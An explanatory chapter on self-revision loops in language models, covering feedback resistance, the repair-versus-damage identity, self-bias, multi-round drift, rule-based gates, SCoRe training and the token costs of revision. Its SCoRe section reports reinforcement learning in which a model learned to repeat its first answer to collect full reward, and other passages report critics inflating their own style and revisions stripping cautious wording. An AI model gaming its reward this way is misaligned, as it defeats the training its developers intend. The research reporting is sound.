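A reviser can act on a word counter's feedback without knowing anything new. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied harder cases, in which the reviser has to find a better answer. They tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, on nine tasks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and the full solution where one existed, wrote a hint, and a filter removed the final answer from it. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times.

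Better feedback helped. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with these hints, 26.7 points more than when the feedback was only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the hints raised its score by 10.6 points.

The researchers' target was the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. Most of the progress came in the first two to four attempts, and after ten, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. When asked to multiply five-digit numbers in base 16, no model got more than 20% right, although the feedback could show every intermediate product and left out only the final sum.

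Jiang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that the two Claude models never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to *feedback resistance*, where the hint was sound but the model did not use it. Poor hints accounted for at most 31%. Two human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

These percentages cover only the hardest questions, because the sample excluded every question that a hint had already fixed. The label also covers both models that ignore a hint and models that cannot carry it out. One of the researchers' examples looks like stubbornness. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. The hint identified the focus on wheat as the mistake, but the model gave another argument for wheat, although it had three other options.

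The researchers could not find the cause of the resistance. A model's confidence in its first answer, its familiarity with the subject and the length of its reasoning did not predict it. Raising the temperature with each attempt helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those already marked wrong helped more, but a gap remained. Three Llama models mostly got stuck on different questions, overlapping by at most 36%, so passing a question to another model when one gets stuck may sometimes work.

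Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, also separated noticing an error from correcting it. When they told models which answers were wrong, some models recovered more often than random reshuffling of the answers would have, and others less often. The weaker step varied with the task and the model.

### What a critique has to contain

The strongest evidence that the critique can limit the loop comes from RefineBench's checklist problems. Lee and colleagues varied how much information the reviser received about the faults in its answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that met every checklist item after four revisions.

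| Model | No help | Full checklist | Missed items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Both models could make most of the corrections once they knew what to correct. When Lee and colleagues told models about only half of the checklist items, the models dealt with those but still struggled with the rest.

The reviser mattered here too. Given a list of the items they had missed, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 22.7%. Among strong models, GPT-5 reached 79.0% and the older GPT-4.1 reached 95.5%, although GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it was also the judge.

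These results can be reconciled with Yang and colleagues' finding that the critic's size hardly matters, because their large and small critics both saw only the request and the draft. Lee and colleagues' feedback came from checklists based on reference answers, which no critic could have worked out from the draft alone. A checklist, a test run or a word counter can therefore improve a critique more than a larger critic does. Yen and colleagues similarly found that revisions tended to fix far more of the failed requirements when the critiques were written with access to the grading criteria.

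The same distinction explains why specific feedback mattered so much in the Self-Refine experiments. ChatGPT can easily turn a positive review into a negative one, so the feedback helped by giving it a reason to change particular phrases. Even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters can usually provide such feedback, and a larger critic only adds more of it. Once the critique identifies real faults, a weaker model is still limited by its ability to fix them without disturbing the rest. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) accordingly judges a critique by whether a particular reviser acts on it and improves the aspect in question, as well as by how sound it looks.

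For strong models, which step is harder depends on the task. Yen and colleagues compared models after five independent attempts and after five attempts with feedback in between. On 30 requests with complex instructions, feedback reduced the gap between the best and worst of seven models from 33 percentage points to 7. Once a model knows which instruction it missed, following it is usually simple. On 40 programming tasks, details of the failed tests widened the gap among four models from 11 points to 52. A failed test shows that the code is wrong, but the model still has to find the cause and fix it. Some models resubmitted the same attempt, and some revisions addressed every comment but broke a requirement the previous version had met.

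## When does revising make an answer worse?

Because a round of revision can break things that were already right, whether it helps overall depends partly on how good the first answers are. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express this as an identity. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that the round repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

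Δ = (1 − p)r − pd

The first term counts repairs and the second counts damage. The earlier calculation for requirements, such as those in the email to Priya, had the same form, with b in place of d. Revising improves accuracy only when

p < r / (r + d)

Suppose a round of revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts with 60% correct gains 8 points from repairs and loses 3 from spoiled answers, so it ends up 5 points better. At 80%, the gains and losses cancel out. At 95%, it gains 1 point and loses 4.75, so its accuracy falls by almost 4 points. To break even at 95%, the round could spoil no more than about 1% of right answers.

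Revising therefore helps less when first drafts are better, unless the damage rate also falls. The same loop can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. A stronger model may also revise more carefully, so developers need to measure r and d for each model and task. The damage rate includes every correct answer lost, whatever the cause. In one of Yang, Li and colleagues' tests, the loop discarded a working program when the reviser returned nothing.

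### Gains that depended on knowing the right answer

*Intrinsic self-correction* is revision without any outside information. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested it by having models answer questions, then review their answers and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to school mathematics problems and common-sense questions.

| Model and task | First answer | After two rounds | Two rounds, stopping once correct |
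|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched, as in two earlier studies that reported large gains. This sets d to zero, so the score can't fall, but it requires already having the correct answer, which makes asking the model unnecessary.

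Without that help, the models could not reliably tell whether their answers were right. Asking them for a review also pushed them to change their answers. Llama 2's mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round when the prompt told it to report any serious problems. The score fell only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research published up to May 2024 and found no major study that showed intrinsic self-correction working on general tasks under fair conditions. They considered a test unfair if the drafting step got a weaker prompt or less information than the revision step. For example, some systems searched the web only when revising, although they could have searched before drafting.

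The survey "When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?" found that self-correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, such as the result of running code, or when developers had trained a model for it, often on more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on a few tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to produce. For instance, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

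A later experiment shows how a score can rise even though the model learns little from its mistakes. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply trick questions that had an obvious but wrong answer and had not been used in published tests. In a well-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Three AI judges then checked each question the models supplied.

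The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after the models reflected on their failures. Only the failed questions went into the second round, so revision could not make the valid ones worse, and d was again zero. When a second attempt also failed, it had the same type of fault as the first 85% of the time, against 75% expected by chance. For example, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in number, wrongly reasoned that it did not come from a published test, and chose it again on the second attempt.

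The models repeated their earlier fault only about 11 points more often than chance would predict. The stronger evidence against reflection is that simply telling a model to try again worked about as well as two of the three methods that used its own advice. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from having a second chance.

### Critics that find faults in correct work

In a real loop, nobody marks the correct answers in advance, so the critic has to recognize them and leave them alone. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a study of Self-Refine on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, found that critics often reported faults in working programs, and the reviser then introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. Self-Refine did not reliably raise the share of programs that passed, and often lowered it. Smaller critics made the problem worse.

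*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) found a similar result with seven models and three sets of Python problems. One round of Self-Refine lowered correctness in 16 of the 21 combinations, by up to 8.07 percentage points, and raised it in four. Every comparison used the same first drafts, so random variation between drafts cannot explain the losses.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the break-even rule. Four models translated plain-language problems into formal specifications for a solver program. If the specification ran, the same model reviewed it and rewrote it once. If it did not run, the model got the solver's error message instead. The table gives the percentage of correct results for some of the combinations. The last column is for a method, discussed below,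 that replaces the model's review with fixed rules.

| Model and task | First draft | After self-review | After rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | 75.0 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 85.0 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, constraint problems | 17.5 | 29.6 | 42.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, planning | 79.7 | 70.3 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, planning | 15.2 | 8.0 | 16.3 |

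On the same logic problems, self-review helped Haiku and hurt the stronger Sonnet. The identity also predicts Sonnet's loss in planning, since errors in that benchmark limited the achievable score to 80.7% and Sonnet's drafts already scored close to that. But Qwen3-Coder started with few correct plans and lost almost half of them, so a weak first draft doesn't guarantee a gain. The model also has to be able to fix its errors.

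Across all tasks and models, self-review made 11.8% of the initially correct specifications incorrect. On the logic problems, the two Claude models reported a fault in all of the wrong specifications and in 90.6% of the correct ones. Their reviews hardly distinguished right from wrong, and objecting this often puts every correct answer at risk of a harmful revision. ChatGPT had the opposite problem in the Self-Refine experiments, where it approved nearly all of the mathematics solutions, which leaves very little to be repaired.

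### A model's preference for its own style

A critic may be too lenient because it is judging its own work. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tested for this *self-bias* in six model families, four languages and three tasks, and found it in all of them. Over repeated rounds, the models' texts became more fluent but did not necessarily improve in ways the task required, such as translation accuracy or the number of required concepts included. The models tended to favour text in their own style. A critic with this bias gives high marks to changes that don't help the user, so the loop keeps them.

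Larger models showed less self-bias, and feedback from outside the model reduced it significantly. A different model can provide this feedback, but it has to be a competent critic. The specially trained critic in the DeCRIM experiments improved Mistral's results, whereas the smaller critics on LiveCodeBench made revision less reliable. Moving the draft to a new session avoids the blind spot that Tsui found for errors in a model's own text, but it is a weaker remedy because the same model still judges its own style.

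### What happens over many rounds

If r and d stayed the same in every round, the share of correct answers would settle at the break-even point, r/(r + d), whatever it was at the start. With r at 20% and d at 5%, the break-even point is 80%. A model that starts at 95% would fall to 91% after one round, 88% after two and about 81% after ten, while a model that starts at 60% would rise towards 80%.

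Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured how often revision breaks correct programs and repairs wrong ones by having two small models repeatedly search programs for bugs. The models saw only the current version of the program and could not run it. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and fixed one bug at a time, each round broke 29.3% of the correct versions and repaired 6.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, about 17% of the programs would be correct in the long run. When it started from wrong programs and rewrote the whole file each time, each round repaired 10.1% of the wrong versions and broke 7.3% of the correct ones, for a long-run level of 58%.

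Many of these loops never stopped on their own. The model made a change, undid it some rounds later and then made it again. Some loops alternated between a correct and an incorrect version of the program. Rewriting the whole file caused fewer of these cycles than making one small change at a time, perhaps because the model could keep the logic consistent.

A loop can also drift away from the task. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested four models over 12 turns on programming, mathematics and research ideas. At each turn, the model saw only its previous answer and a short instruction such as "improve it". Under one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90% of the programming problems on the first turn, but high pass rates like this often fell close to zero by the fourth. With vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. The later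 prompts left out the original problem, which probably explains part of the collapse. Self-Refine avoids this by repeating the request in every prompt.

In mathematics, accuracy rose over the 12 turns, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The best instruction was to explain each step in more detail. The gains are consistent with the break-even rule, since low starting accuracy leaves many wrong answers to fix. Javaji and colleagues recommend continuing for longer in mathematics, but stopping or starting afresh in programming if no correct solution has appeared after three or four turns.

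*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* supports early stopping for code. In tests that gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten attempts at repair, 53% of the total gain came from the first attempt. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model returned the same wrong program ten times in a row. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if a separate first attempt at the same task had succeeded. Repair therefore worked mostly on tasks that the model could already solve some of the time.

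Revising a program can make it easier to attack even if it still passes all its functional tests. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 code samples in which critical security vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds of revision meant to improve the code.

Polishing prose can be much more stable. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times in a row, telling it to preserve every claim and number. At a temperature of 0, the first rewrite changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, the changes also shrank quickly, but small rewordings continued.

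One suggested rule is to stop when two rewrites in a row each change less than 2% of the text and alter its length by less than 3%. This avoids unnecessary model calls, but it shows only that the model has run out of changes to make. An AI judge preferred the last version of each of the ten abstracts it read and gave every version full marks for technical accuracy. That judgement needs some caution, because the score for concise writing rose by 0.3 points in the first round and by 0.8 over the next nine, although most of the editing took place early on.

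Revising for style can change a paragraph's claims, even when the prompt forbids it. *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal", though the paragraphs already matched their data and were suitably cautious. Revisions could drift from the original claims by adding unsupported numbers, making stronger comparisons or deleting words such as "may". Explicit rules against these changes eliminated added superlatives, but the drift rate was still 60% to 63%. The models kept deleting cautious wording as they tidied the sentences, and a critic that judges only style would count those deletions as improvements.

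### Letting a program decide whether to keep the rewrite

Running the code gives the critic evidence that doesn't depend on its own judgment. In the study of 21 combinations of models and Python problems, Self-Debug, which revises a program after executing it, improved correctness in 16 combinations and left it unchanged in the other five. The largest gain was 9.57 points, and the method rarely broke correct programs. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) likewise found that feeding execution errors back to seven models raised the pass rates of all seven.

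Vaccarino and colleagues studied the harder case in which a specification runs but has the wrong meaning. Their method, DRAGO, uses fixed rules to compare the specification with the problem. One rule checks whether the specification declares as many objects as the problem mentions. On the logic problems, the checks flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications but also 42.6% of the correct ones. The model's own reviews raised far more false alarms.

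As a second safeguard against the remaining false alarms, DRAGO keeps a rewrite only if it runs and the rules flag fewer faults in it than in the old version. On the correct specifications, this check rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken the answer. DRAGO broke 1.3% of correct specifications and was 8.7 points more accurate than self-review.

The gate blocks bad rewrites, while the rules detect errors. Without the gate, accuracy on the logic problems fell by 5.1 points. But adding the gate to self-review raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, because the gate cannot produce good rewrites. The rules can also miss a condition left out of a specification, because the specification can still run without errors.

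A similar gate could protect parts of an ordinary text. For the email to Priya, a program could keep the old version whenever a rewrite drops "Room 204" or "10:00" or moves further from 100 words, but it could not check whether the new version was less polite.

### Training a model to correct itself

Making a model less likely to edit is an easy way to protect correct answers, but it can also leave wrong ones unrepaired. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern inside Qwen2.5-7B that was active when the model classified a program as buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it preserved every correct program but repaired none of the wrong ones.

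Training can accidentally have the same effect. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. After each answer, a prompt told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 10% of its wrong answers.

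The researchers first trained the model on examples in which a correct answer followed a wrong one. After this training, it changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers. When they also included examples in which a correct answer stayed correct, the model's accuracy was 55.0% on both attempts, and revising neither corrected wrong answers nor made correct ones wrong. They call this *behaviour collapse*. The examples also came from an earlier version of the model, and what it learned from those mistakes did not carry over well to the mistakes it made after training.

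Reinforcement learning solves the second problem because the model practises on its own current mistakes. But rewarding correct answers still led to collapse. A model can get the full reward either by repairing a poor first answer or by giving the best first answer it can and repeating it. Both strategies score equally well on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat its first answer.

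Their method, SCoRe, prevents this in two stages. In the first, the model earns its reward for the second answer only, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. It can't improve its score by perfecting the first answer, so it has to learn to repair. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also gets a bonus:

bonus = α · (score of second answer − score of first answer)

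A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, for example, the second answer earns 3 points in total for correcting a wrong first answer, 1 for staying right, 0 for staying wrong, and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Repeating the first answer therefore no longer earns as much as correcting it.

After training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and made 2.3% of its right ones wrong, which moved its break-even point from about 24% to 86%. The change in accuracy from revising was 15.6 points better than in the untrained model, and 14.4 of those points came from spoiling fewer right answers. Another Gemini model trained this way went from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts on a set of programming problems.

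Both stages contributed to the 4.4-point gain between the first and second mathematics answers. The gain fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained only to give a good single answer got 61.8% right at first and 59.4% after revising. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction, so the gain might not continue in later rounds.

Researchers have since tried other ways to train models to revise. Javaji and colleagues describe ARIES, a 2025 method that repeatedly collects a model's refinements and trains it to prefer the better ones, with gains on general requests and mathematics. Wang-Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 method that trains a bug-fixing model alongside another model that creates bugs for it. SCoRe needs an automatic way to score each answer during training, which is available for mathematics problems and for code with tests.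 For an email or an essay, the score would have to come from human judgements or an AI judge, and the reviser could learn any bias in those judgements.

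## What does each extra round cost in money and time?

The price of a round depends on how many tokens the model reads and how many it writes. Both counts depend on the lengths of the request, the draft and the critique.

### The price of one round

Let x be the number of tokens in the request, n the number in the draft and c the number in the critique, and suppose that every new version is as long as the draft. In the simplest loop, each call receives only the latest version. The critic reads the request and the draft and writes the critique. The reviser reads all three and writes a new version. One round therefore adds

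input tokens: (x + n) + (x + n + c) = 2x + 2n + c

output tokens: c + n

The table assumes a request of 500 tokens, a draft of 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) and a critique of 500 tokens. It uses the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which are $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Yang, Li and colleagues use the same rates in their cost comparison. The table also assumes that the model writes 50 tokens a second and reads its input instantly.

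| Rounds | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single pass) | 500 | 2,000 | $0.042 | 40 s |
| 1 | 6,000 | 4,500 | $0.114 | 90 s |
| 2 | 11,500 | 7,000 | $0.186 | 140 s |
| 3 | 17,000 | 9,500 | $0.258 | 190 s |

Each round costs $0.072, or 1.7 times as much as the original draft. The critique costs $0.020 and the rewrite costs $0.052. Most of the rewrite's cost comes from generating 2,000 tokens again, although many of them may be unchanged.

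The factor of 1.7 applies to other leading models too, because their output tokens also cost five times as much as their input tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Neon at $3 and $15. At this ratio, a round with a full rewrite costs at least 1.4 times as much as the draft, however short the request and critique are, because the rewrite costs as much to generate as the draft did, and the critic and the reviser each add a fifth of that by reading the draft. The ratio differs for some open models, such as Qwen3-Next, whose output tokens cost eight times as much as its input tokens in Yang, Li and colleagues' price list. This lowers the minimum to 1.25.

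Thinking tokens, which count as output, raise all these figures. If every call in the example used 1,000 thinking tokens, a single pass would cost $0.062 and take 60 seconds. A three-round loop, which has seven calls, would cost $0.398 and take five and a half minutes.

### Keeping the earlier drafts

In Self-Refine, the reviser also receives every earlier draft and critique, so its prompt grows by n + c tokens each round. Over R rounds, this adds

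extra input tokens = (n + c) · R(R − 1) / 2

The extra input grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. In the example, it is 7,500 tokens after three rounds, which raises the cost from $0.258 to $0.288. After ten rounds it is 112,500 tokens, which raises the cost from $0.76 to $1.21. If the critic also receives the whole history, three rounds cost $0.318.

In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth by having the model replace the history with a new summary of limited length each round. Writing the summary takes output tokens, but the prompt stays about the same size however many rounds the loop runs.

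### What caching saves

Providers also discount text that a model has recently processed. The model computes internal states for each token in a prompt. With *prompt caching*, the provider saves these states and can reuse them for a later request that begins with exactly the same text. If anything near the start changes, the model has to process everything after the change again. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put material that stays the same first and to add new messages at the end without rewriting earlier ones.

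According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, saving text to the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back on Opus 5.5 costs 5% of the normal input price. Cache reads also cost 5% of the normal input price on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. On Opus 5.5, the saved text must be at least 512 tokens, so the 500-token request in the example is too short to cache by itself.

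Caching still helps a little in the example, because the critic and the reviser both read the request and the draft. If both prompts begin with that text and end with their separate instructions, a round costs $0.065 instead of $0.072. Three rounds then cost $0.237.

A loop that keeps its whole history in one growing conversation benefits much more from reusing saved states. Its cost after three rounds falls from $0.318 to about $0.237, the same as for the loop that resends only the latest draft. But the critic then sees the draft as its own earlier message, and Tsui found that models without thinking tokens often overlook errors there. If the loop summarises the history instead, each new summary changes the start of the prompt, so the model can no longer reuse the saved states for what follows.

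Caching saves the most when the request is long. If the user supplies 20,000 tokens of source material, a draft and one round would cost $0.348 without caching and $0.216 with it. The model reads the material three times, and with caching the second and third readings cost almost nothing.

The five minutes run from the start of the request that last used the saved text. If a model takes four minutes to write its answer, the next call has to start within about a minute of the answer ending to reuse that text. A person who reads the draft before the next round will often take longer than that. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, but saving text to it costs twice the normal input price.

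Caching saves less time than money unless the prompt is very long. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* gives figures from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Caching cut the wait for the first token from 11.5 to 2.4 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens, but only from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds for one of 10,000. The example can therefore ignore reading time with little error, since none of its prompts exceeds 8,000 tokens.

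### Shorter rewrites and cheaper critics

Output is the largest cost, so the best way to make a round cheaper is usually to generate less of it. The reviser can return only the passages that change, and a program can insert them into the draft. If the changes come to 300 tokens, the reviser's call costs $0.018 instead of $0.052, and the round takes 16 seconds instead of 50.

Editing adds a small overhead, because the model needs instructions for the editing tool. Anthropic lists 286 extra input tokens for using any tool with Opus 5.5, and 700 for a text editor on its Claude 4 models. If the editor also needs 700 on Opus 5.5, the two add about $0.004 to a round, which then costs $0.042, the same as the original draft. Edits save nothing if the critique calls for a new structure that affects every paragraph.

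A cheaper model can also write the critique. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so its critique would cost $0.0005 instead of $0.020. If Opus still rewrote the full draft each time, three rounds would cost about $0.20. If Opus made edits instead, they would cost about $0.11 and take 88 seconds, compared with $0.258 and 190 seconds for the original loop. Quality might fall only a little, based on the experiments in which critic size mattered least, but smaller critics made revision of programs less reliable.

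Developers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of Opus 5.5. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

Discounts for work that can wait are badly suited to loops, because each call in a loop needs the result of the previous one. OpenAI takes 30% off some background requests that it may take up to two hours to complete. At this discount, a three-round loop of seven calls could take up to 14 hours, while seven independent drafts could all be ready within two hours.

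### What the reader waits for

Many applications *stream* their answers, showing each token as the model writes it. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes about 37 words a second, much faster than people read, so the 40 seconds that a single pass takes hardly matter to a person who starts reading at once.

A loop loses this advantage because the final version does not begin until all the earlier calls have finished. In the example, the reader waits 50 seconds for the first word of the final version with one round and 150 seconds with three. The application could show the first draft in the meantime, but the reader might then act on a mistake that the next version corrects. Streaming makes no difference when a program needs the whole answer before it can use it.

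### Path tokens and total tokens

Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues give formulas for path tokens, which stand for waiting time, and total tokens, which stand for cost:

path tokens = sum of (input + output) over the calls on the final path

total tokens = sum of (input + output) over all calls

In an ordinary revision loop, every call leads to the final answer, so the two are equal. In the example, both are 10,500 after one round.

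Running calls in parallel saves time but not money. Suppose Opus 5.5 writes four drafts of 2,000 tokens and then picks the best. The drafts cost $0.168 either way, but they take 40 seconds in parallel and 160 seconds one after another. Choosing adds about $0.034, since the model has to read all four. The total of about $0.20 is close to the $0.186 for two rounds of revision, which take 140 seconds. The next section discusses whether the chosen draft would be as good as the revised one.

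Parallel work can cost slightly more than the same work done in sequence. Anthropic notes that cached text becomes available only after the first response starts. If a developer sends four requests at once, they would pay full price for a long shared prompt four times. They can avoid this by holding three requests back until the first response starts.

A loop can also run calls in parallel within a round. Three critics could check a draft's facts, length and tone at the same time. They would cost $0.060 instead of $0.020 for one, but the critique step would still take about ten seconds.

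Path tokens are only a rough guide to waiting time because they count reading and writing equally. In the example with four drafts, the final path has 11,000 tokens, and the model reads 8,500 of them while choosing. That reading probably takes a second or two, but writing that many tokens would take almost three minutes. For ordinary prompts, counting only the output tokens on the path gives a better estimate.

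### Measuring the trade-off on ten models

Real models differ in how fast they write and how much they gain from each round. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services and the fashion retailer Zalando measured quality, cost and waiting time together. They tested ten models: four Amazon Nova models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, two Mistral models and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered with no revision, one round or three.

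The four tasks were competition mathematics, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, translating from English into 15 languages, and turning questions into database queries (text-to-SQL). Each round in this study was a single call without a separate critic. The prompt repeated the question and asked the model to restate its answer, thinking step by step.

Every model improved in mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 74% of the problems with no revision, 86% after one round and 88% after three. Nova Micro, the smallest Amazon model, rose from 22% to 71% after one round and 72% after three. Elsewhere the paper reports 30% before revision and 64% after it for this model, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

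Some of the improvement probably came from the prompts. The first mathematics prompt asked only for the answer, while the revision prompt also told the model to think step by step. With that instruction in the first prompt, Nova Micro might have gained much of its 49 points in a single pass, just as GPT-3.5 got much of its gain in the Self-Refine word task from a better drafting prompt. Later rounds added almost nothing, which fits this explanation.

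The researchers also compared revision with thinking budgets of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One round of revision was more accurate than the small budget and took the same time. The large budget was the most accurate setting, solving 93% of problems at $0.0224 and 27.9 seconds each. At the model's price of $15 per million output tokens, that cost corresponds to about 1,500 tokens, or a little over 50 tokens a second. At the cheap end, Claude 3.5 Haiku without revision solved 64% at $0.0015 and 7.5 seconds each, so the most accurate setting cost about 15 times as much for a gain of 29 percentage points.

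Revision was much less useful for database queries. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved consistently, scoring 2.3% higher after one round and 5.6% higher after three than it did without revision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 4.8% worse, and Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku also declined. Choosing a suitable model mattered more than revising, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed three rounds and more than 35 seconds to reach 71%, while Nova Lite reached 74% after one round in about three seconds.

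The researchers then gave the models extra feedback on their queries, either the result of running the query or a verdict from Nova Pro. Revision with this feedback beat revision without it in 61% of the comparisons. Running the query raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score after three rounds from 66.4% to 72.6%. Nova Pro's verdicts lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.7% to 66.8%, so using a poor critic added the cost of extra calls and made the answers worse.

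In translation, revision generally helped the Claude models, but Nova Micro, Lite and Pro scored lower after one round and had not fully recovered after three. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Maverick also scored lower with revision. The score compares each translation with a reference text, so a good rewording can lower it. Nova Pro without revision still scored higher than every Claude setting and was faster than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

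On sentiment classification, one round of revision raised Nova Micro's score from 85% to 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95.7% without revision but cost 18 times as much.

Small differences in these results mean little. Butler and colleagues used only 100 problems each for mathematics and sentiment, so the gain from 86% to 88% is two problems. They report that nearly all differences in mathematics were statistically significant, but their test treated repeated resamples of the same answers as new data, which overstates certainty. The large gains in mathematics and the lack of a general gain in text-to-SQL are safer conclusions.

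They also tested caching with a text-to-SQL prompt of about 1,000 tokens. Caching cut the cost of a three-round loop by up to 28% but barely changed the waiting time.

### Marketing texts at Zalando

The same team used revision in a working system at Lounge by Zalando, a shopping club that adapts its marketing texts for 17 European markets. The texts have to follow each market's rules, such as how formally to address customers and which legal terms to use for a sale. Copywriters had needed two or three days per campaign for the main markets.

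An AI judge compared the system's texts with texts by copywriters. Three human experts then counted guideline violations without knowing which texts the model had revised. The table gives the results with and without revision.

| Market | At least as good as the copywriter's text, by the AI judge | Breaches found by experts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 61% → 62% | 384 → 46 |
| Spanish | 49% → 50% | 49 → 30 |
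| German | 38% → 47% | 15 → 0 |

The experts found that revision greatly improved the French texts, although the judge's scores barely rose and a word-overlap score fell. Someone relying on the automatic scores would have concluded that revising the French texts was a waste of money. Like the tasks that suited Self-Refine, this one has many explicit requirements.

### When to stop

A fixed cap on the number of rounds is the simplest stopping rule, and it makes the maximum cost predictable. A low cap is usually sensible because gains shrink while the price of a round stays the same. At $0.072 a round, each point gained in Self-Refine's constrained-generation task would have cost about 0.6 cents in the first round, 1.1 cents in the second and 2.4 cents in the third.

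A cap limits the number of rounds regardless of whether a draft needs work. The loop can instead stop when the critic approves the draft, which saves the rewrite. In the example, a draft that passes its first critique costs $0.062 and takes 50 seconds, compared with $0.114 and 90 seconds for a full round. If half of all drafts pass, the average cost is $0.088. In Yang, Li and colleagues' tests, where approval ended the process, one round brought the total cost to between 1.2 and 1.9 times that of a single answer on mathematics and programming, compared with 2.7 times for a full round in the example.

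The saving from stopping early depends on a critic that can tell good drafts from bad ones. The Claude models that objected to most correct logic specifications would almost never stop early, while ChatGPT, which approved nearly all of its mathematics solutions, would stop early but leave errors uncorrected. Where a program can check the result, such as by running tests or counting words, it can end the loop as soon as a draft passes, without using any tokens.

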